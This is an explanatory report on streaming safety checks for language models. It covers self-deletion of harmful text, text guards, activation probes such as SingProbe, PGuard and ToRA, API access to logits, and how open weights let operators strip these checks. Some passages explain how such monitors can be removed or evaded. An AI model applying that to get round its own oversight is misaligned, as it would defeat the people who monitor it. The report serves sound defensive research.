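The same network writes the text and judges it, so a prompt that gets the model to write unsafe text can also keep it from deleting that text. A separate guard also makes mistakes, but often different ones. However, a guard's false alarm can cut off the rest of a good answer, while an unnecessary deletion usually causes only a short pause and a rewritten sentence.

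A provider can combine the model's self-correction with a guard. The model first corrects its own text, the guard then checks the text in the buffer, and the server halts the answer if the guard finds any remaining harm. The deletion command also shows that the model has just written something it flagged as harmful, and of what type, so the server could send the rest of the exchange to a slower and more accurate classifier.

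## Who can use the logits, the activations and the weights

Any developer can add a text guard to a chatbot, because the guard needs only the output text. A probe needs access to the model's activations, and only someone who can change the weights can train a model to delete its own mistakes. The table compares four parties: a laboratory that serves its own model, a cloud company that hosts another company's weights, a developer who builds on a closed model's API, and a person who runs open weights at home.

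| Can they... | Laboratory | Cloud host | Developer on a closed API | Person at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the logits? | All of them | All of them | A few at most, after sampling | All of them |
| Read the activations? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change the sampler? | Yes | Yes | A few settings at most | Yes |
| Hold text back from users? | Yes | Yes | Yes, on their own server | Yes |
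| Be sure the check stays on? | On its own service | On its own service | Only their own check | Only on their own machine |

The cloud host's column describes what is technically possible. If the weights are open, the host can change the serving software as it likes. A laboratory that supplies a closed model can forbid such changes by contract, even though the activations exist on the host's machines.

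A laboratory with a closed model can apply the same classifier to every user. Once it releases the weights, it can enforce the classifier only on its own service. A developer using a closed API controls the check in their own app but not the provider's check, which may fail without stopping the answer. Azure, for example, still returns answers when its filters are down.

### Matching methods to access

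*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) calls a separate text guard the best option for anyone who can see only a model's inputs and outputs. A developer in that position can still use whole-answer checking, chunked release or parallel checking on their own server.

Khatri and colleagues also trained a small probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to recognise harmful prompts. On Aegis 2.0 its F1 was 83.5, slightly above the best text guard in their comparison (81.9). On BeaverTails it was 82.7, well below the best text guard (89.9). The probe reached 99% on a third dataset, but only after the researchers left out the prompts that disguised their purpose. These results don't show that activations make a guard more accurate. The probe's clearer advantage is that it ran in under a millisecond and needed no second language model.

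The researchers add that an attacker can't see the signal a probe reads. This is true of a closed model, but anyone who downloads open weights can compute the same activations.

A developer can also choose the best of several complete answers using only their text, but pays for all of them. Rewinding also requires restarting the model from a chosen point in its own answer. Some APIs allow this, but Anthropic normally doesn't for Opus 4.8.

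Methods that alter next-token scores need the logit of every token in the vocabulary at every step, before the sampler draws a token. Some APIs offer partial substitutes. They may return log-probabilities for the chosen token and a few alternatives, or accept a logit bias, a fixed number that the server adds to the logits of tokens the developer names. In the onion example, a bias of −2 on "gas" would lower its probability from 70.5% to about 24%. But the developer sets the bias before the answer starts, so it can't change based on what the model writes, and it would lower the logit of "gas" just as much in advice about a gas leak.

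In principle, a developer could get around this by requesting one token at a time, choosing from the listed alternatives and sending the extended text back. If each request takes 200 milliseconds, a 500-token answer takes 100 seconds instead of 10. A list of 20 alternatives also leaves out nearly all of a 100,000-token vocabulary, so if all 20 lead to harmful text, the software has no harmless option to choose.

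### What the APIs expose

OpenAI's *Create a model response* documents an option that returns the log-probability of each output token and of its most likely alternatives. Support for settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" but still gets log-probabilities from GPT-5.1. A 2025 copy of Microsoft's documentation lists log-probabilities, logit bias and temperature as unsupported on reasoning models.

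GPT-5.1 can run with its reasoning switched off, which probably explains the exception. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't allow this, according to OpenAI's *model guidance*, so it probably returns no log-probabilities.

Google also seems to have stopped returning log-probabilities from its newest models. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* showed developers how to print the log-probabilities of chosen and alternative tokens. A later post by J_Kvt on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reported that neither model returned them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Someone who appears to be Google staff replied that this was intended for all 3.X models. Anthropic's API has traditionally returned text without log-probabilities. A developer who builds on the newest closed models should therefore plan to work with text alone.

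The reply on Google's forum gave no reason for the change. One likely reason is that log-probabilities make a model easier to copy. Suppose a competitor is training its own model to imitate the onion answer. The text reveals only that the next word was "gas". The log-probabilities reveal that "gas" had a probability of 70.5%, "chemical" 26% and "smell" 3.5%. After n samples, an estimate of a probability p has a standard error of

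√(p(1 − p) / n)

The competitor would have to sample that one word about 480 times to estimate the 26% from text alone with a standard error of two percentage points.

Someone with enough complete sets of logits could also work out the size of the model's last layer and some information about its weights. That layer typically multiplies a list of a few thousand activations by a fixed table of weights to produce 100,000 or more logits, so the logits can vary in only a few thousand independent ways.

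These companies worry about others copying their models, and Anthropic's classifiers for Fable screen for attempts to collect answers for distillation. Providers may also withhold log-probabilities because they give an attacker finer feedback on how close a prompt came to working. Another possible reason is that, in a reasoning model, the probabilities in the final answer depend on private reasoning and might reveal some of it. Withholding these numbers limits what outside developers can build, but the provider's own safety staff can still use them.

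### Adding a probe to a serving engine

Laboratories and cloud hosts run models on serving engines, programs that answer many users at once. Two widely used open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, use continuous batching to keep the graphics processor (GPU) busy. Each pass through the model handles tokens from many conversations, and conversations join or leave the batch between passes.

This makes it hard to tell whose activations a probe is reading. Suppose Ana has sent a six-token prompt while Ben and Chloe are receiving answers. In one pass, rows 0 to 3 of the activations belong to the first four tokens of Ana's prompt, row 4 to Ben and row 5 to Chloe. Ben's answer then ends, and in the next pass rows 0 and 1 belong to the last two tokens of Ana's prompt and row 2 to Chloe. A probe that still used the old layout would attribute Chloe's text to Ana and might halt Ana's answer instead of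 Chloe's.

vLLM lets developers add their own sampling code, in components called logits processors. But these receive only the final logits, as Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, points out, so they can ban a word but can't run a probe. Khatri's open-source library, Undercurrent, published in November 2026, attaches to the model's layers inside vLLM and uses the engine's schedule to match each row to a conversation and a token.

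With Llama-type models, vLLM postpones one addition until the next layer, so code that copies the obvious list of numbers gets only the latest part of the calculation. A probe would run on these incomplete numbers without raising an error, but its scores would be meaningless. Undercurrent avoids this by doing the addition itself, which Khatri checked by comparing the captured activations with those from a simpler engine.

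An operator can run an Undercurrent probe inline or asynchronously. With an inline probe, generation pauses until the probe returns a result, and in vLLM it pauses for every conversation in the batch. If the probe takes 250 milliseconds to check one answer in a batch of 32, all 32 answers pause for that long, which is enough time to generate about 12 tokens of each at 50 tokens a second. The operator can set a time limit and decide whether a late result counts as a pass or a halt.

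An asynchronous probe works through a queue while the model keeps writing. When the queue is full, the library discards the oldest entries by default. In one test, a probe that needed 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model, missed roughly half the tokens. When Khatri made the model wait for space in the queue, the probe missed none, but generation slowed by 53%.

Even when a safety check is fast, the halt takes effect late because vLLM schedules a whole pass before checking for cancelled requests. The model therefore generates at least one more token after the one that triggered the halt, and possibly a few more when the server is busy. Delaying the display by a few extra tokens would cover this.

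Khatri designed Undercurrent for live traffic but measured its overhead only with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop CPU. The effect on speed was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Eight inline probes took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the 47 milliseconds the laptop needed to generate one. Undercurrent runs its probes on the CPU even when the model is on a GPU. If the GPU generated 50 tokens a second, 1.28 milliseconds would be about 6% of the time per token, not counting the time to copy the activations to the CPU.

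The vLLM version is still experimental, so the paper's subtitle seems premature in calling the library "production-grade". It supports only one release of vLLM, and Khatri has validated it only with a single worker process, whereas the largest models need several. The operator also has to turn off a common speed-up in which the GPU replays a recorded sequence of operations, because the replay skips the code that captures the activations.

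Speculative decoding adds another difficulty. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass and keeps everything before the first token it rejects. Say the draft has four tokens and the large model rejects the third. The large model has computed activations for all four, but the last two belong to text the user will never see. A probe that keeps a moving average, like Anthropic's, must reset the average to its value after the second token. A method that changes the logits must also apply the change when the large model checks the draft, or a banned word could get through.

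### Probes for models that anyone can run

*SingProbe Technical Report* (Sing Team, 2026) describes ready-made probes for 29 open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek. The team, part of the Chinese company Ant Group, also provides versions of vLLM and SGLang that run the probes. Each probe reads three of the model's layers and produces scores for harmful requests, harmful answers and invented facts. SingProbe added less than 0.5% to the time per token with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests.

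Like Anthropic's probe, SingProbe is trained so that the highest-scoring tokens influence the loss most. But those scores are nearly random early in training, so SingProbe gives all tokens equal influence until the scores have spread out. With the same model and data, SingProbe's average F1 on complete answers was 87.3, compared with 86.5 for the SingProbe team's reproduction of Anthropic's method and 85.4 when all tokens had equal influence throughout training. SingProbe and the reproduction were almost equally good at locating the harmful tokens.

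A probe's quality depends on the model it reads. The Sing Team had two of Ant Group's models write answers. Nobody had labelled the answers, so the team compared each of four guards with the majority verdict of the other three. SingProbe had the highest F1 (64.5) on the stronger model, Ling-3.0-flash, but the lowest (47.3) on the weaker Ling-3.0-tiny. This matters for home users, who often have to run small models.

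Someone who controls the generation loop can also use SingProbe's scores to choose what the model writes next. The Sing Team had the model write 24 possible next passages for each of 16 unfinished answers. Discarding the highest-scoring half reduced the share of harmful endings from about 76% to 53%. That is still far too high for a chatbot, but the team had deliberately picked answers that could end harmlessly or harmfully.

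*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers working with the Chinese company Alibaba, focuses on making a probe fast inside SGLang. A probe does little arithmetic, but the GPU may have to stop while the main processor reads the probe's score. PGuard lets SGLang continue and collects the scores later. It can also update its memory at every token but compute a score only at intervals, such as every tenth token. For one version of PGuard, these and similar changes reduced the slowdown from 3.3–4.9% to about 1%.

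PGuard's best average F1 on harmful answers was 86.0, above Qwen3Guard-Stream's 83.0 but below the 88.1 of a separate guard that reasons before giving a verdict. NExT-Guard did well in its developers' tests but scored only 63.4 here and wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless answers in XSTest, although Lin and colleagues had to choose its threshold themselves. On real conversations from WildChat, which they treated as harmless, PGuard flagged between 4.4% and 5.4% of answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 1.9%. At its rate, PGuard would be better used to alert a second guard than to halt answers by itself. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, a second guard cut the share of blocked answers from 0.215% to 0.056%.

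Of the harmful answers it caught, PGuard flagged 86% within the first tenth of their length. Like SCM's similar figure, this is measured from the start of the answer, and the Sing Team observes that most harmful answers in existing datasets turn harmful near the start. Every new chatbot needs its own PGuard, even one from the same model family. The jailbreak tests used fixed prompts, so they don't show how PGuard would perform against attackers who adapt to it.

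### A second reading at little extra cost

*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) describes a check designed for one person using a model on their own computer. There, the GPU spends most of each step moving weights from memory and has arithmetic capacity to spare. The researchers used a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the GPU moves about 1.2 gigabytes for each token.

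ToRA uses the weights in the top half of the chatbot model twice each time the GPU loads them, first to produce the next token as usual and then, with small trained adjustments, to score the text for harm. The scoring calculation reuses the chatbot's stored calculations for earlier tokens, so it needs very little extra memory. With about 2,000 tokens of context, ToRA added 3.5% to the time per token, SingProbe added 1.6%, and a separate Qwen3Guard-Stream model of the same size as the chatbot added 86%.

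The researchers tested all three on the 813 harmful answers from the Qwen team's timing test. They set each guard's threshold to flag at most 5% of 1,703 harmless answers, and then at most 1%. They measured the delay from the start of the sentence people marked as the first harmful one.

| | ToRA | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers detected, 5% setting | 83.6% | 84.7% | 71.8% |
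| Median delay in tokens, 5% setting | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Harmful answers detected, 1% setting | 59.5% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| Median delay in tokens, 1% setting | 8.3 | 17 | 12 |

ToRA caught nearly as many harmful answers as the dedicated guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, and caught them sooner. This may be partly because ToRA fires after one high score, while Qwen3Guard-Stream fires only after two in a row. At the stricter setting, both missed about four in ten harmful answers.

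The table makes the comparison with SingProbe look more even than it is. At the 5% setting, ToRA raised false alarms on 8.3% of a separate set of harmless answers from BeaverTails, and SingProbe on 4.8%. SingProbe's threshold was therefore stricter in practice, which would lower its detection rate.

The guards' ranking also depends on the test. ToRA learned where harm begins from labels produced by Qwen3Guard-Stream, and the timing test comes from the team that built that guard. The order changed on SingStreamBench, the Sing Team's own test, where Zibakhsh and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a guard scores a harmful answer higher than a harmless one. SingProbe's AUC was 98.6%, compared with 94.5% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 92.8% for ToRA. The same language model labelled both SingStreamBench and SingProbe's training data. Each probe may do better when the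 test labels resemble the ones it learned from.

ToRA's detection results come from one small model and from replayed answers. Its low overhead depends on serving one conversation at a time, because batching and speculative decoding both use up the spare arithmetic capacity it relies on. The 86% overhead for the separate guard applies only when the guard is as large as the chatbot. The same guard would add far less to a chatbot 50 times its size.

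### What open weights change

ToRA is designed so that the chatbot writes exactly the same text with the check on or off. This benefits users who want the check, but it also means that anyone who removes it gets the same model, slightly faster. The same is true of SingProbe and PGuard, which leave the chatbot's weights unchanged.

Training a model to refuse or to delete harmful text puts the protection in the weights, so an operator can't remove it just by leaving out a separate program. But someone who has the weights can change them, and can also change the sampler that the protection depends on.

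Checks on open-weight models therefore protect operators who choose to install them, and those operators' users. A school could run an open-weight model with a probe, and its pupils couldn't switch the probe off because the school controls the server. But these checks can't protect the public from an operator determined to misuse the model, because the operator chooses which software runs.

DeepSeek's app deleted a partly displayed answer in a case of political censorship. In January 2025, a user in Mexico asked it whether free speech was a legitimate right in China. The app began showing an answer that called the state itself "the primary threat", then deleted everything mid-sentence and proposed a chat about maths, coding and logic. BGR's *Here's another reason not to use DeepSeek AI* (2025) relays this account from The Guardian. DeepSeek had released the weights of the model, R1, and BGR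 adds that a downloaded copy doesn't come with the same censorship as the app.

Running R1 outside DeepSeek's service would stop the deletions, because the filter belongs to the service and isn't part of the weights. It wouldn't guarantee a full answer, because the weights may still contain some censorship. Training alone could produce the evasive answers that Li received in Chinese. BGR's evidence is second-hand, and a better test would be to put the same questions to the app and to a downloaded copy.

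Leaving out the filter benefits the reader when it blocks an answer about free speech, but leaving it out is just as easy when it blocks weapons instructions, and that could endanger other people.

Most people use hosted versions, and BGR similarly says that most people won't install R1 themselves. A guard on the popular services therefore reaches nearly everyone at risk of accidental harm, such as bad medical advice. That isn't enough to prevent deliberate misuse. Suppose a million people use a model and 99.9% of them go through a host with a good guard. The other 1,000 are likely to include the people who had a reason to avoid the guard, and one of them could be enough to cause the most serious harms.

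The cost of hardware offers some protection. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs a terabyte of memory, far more than a home computer has. But a determined operator can rent the hardware or look for a host that doesn't run a guard.

Several companies that release open-weight chatbots also publish guards, including Meta (Llama Guard), Google (ShieldGemma) and Alibaba (Qwen3Guard). These are separate models, so downloading a chatbot doesn't install one, and running a second model at home can slow the chatbot considerably. Ant Group's probes for its own Ling 3.0 models come closer to a built-in check.

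SingProbe also covers DeepSeek models, so someone running one at home could still check for dangerous answers without the app's filter. They would need to look at the settings first, because one of SingProbe's seven categories of risky request is "Politically Sensitive Content".
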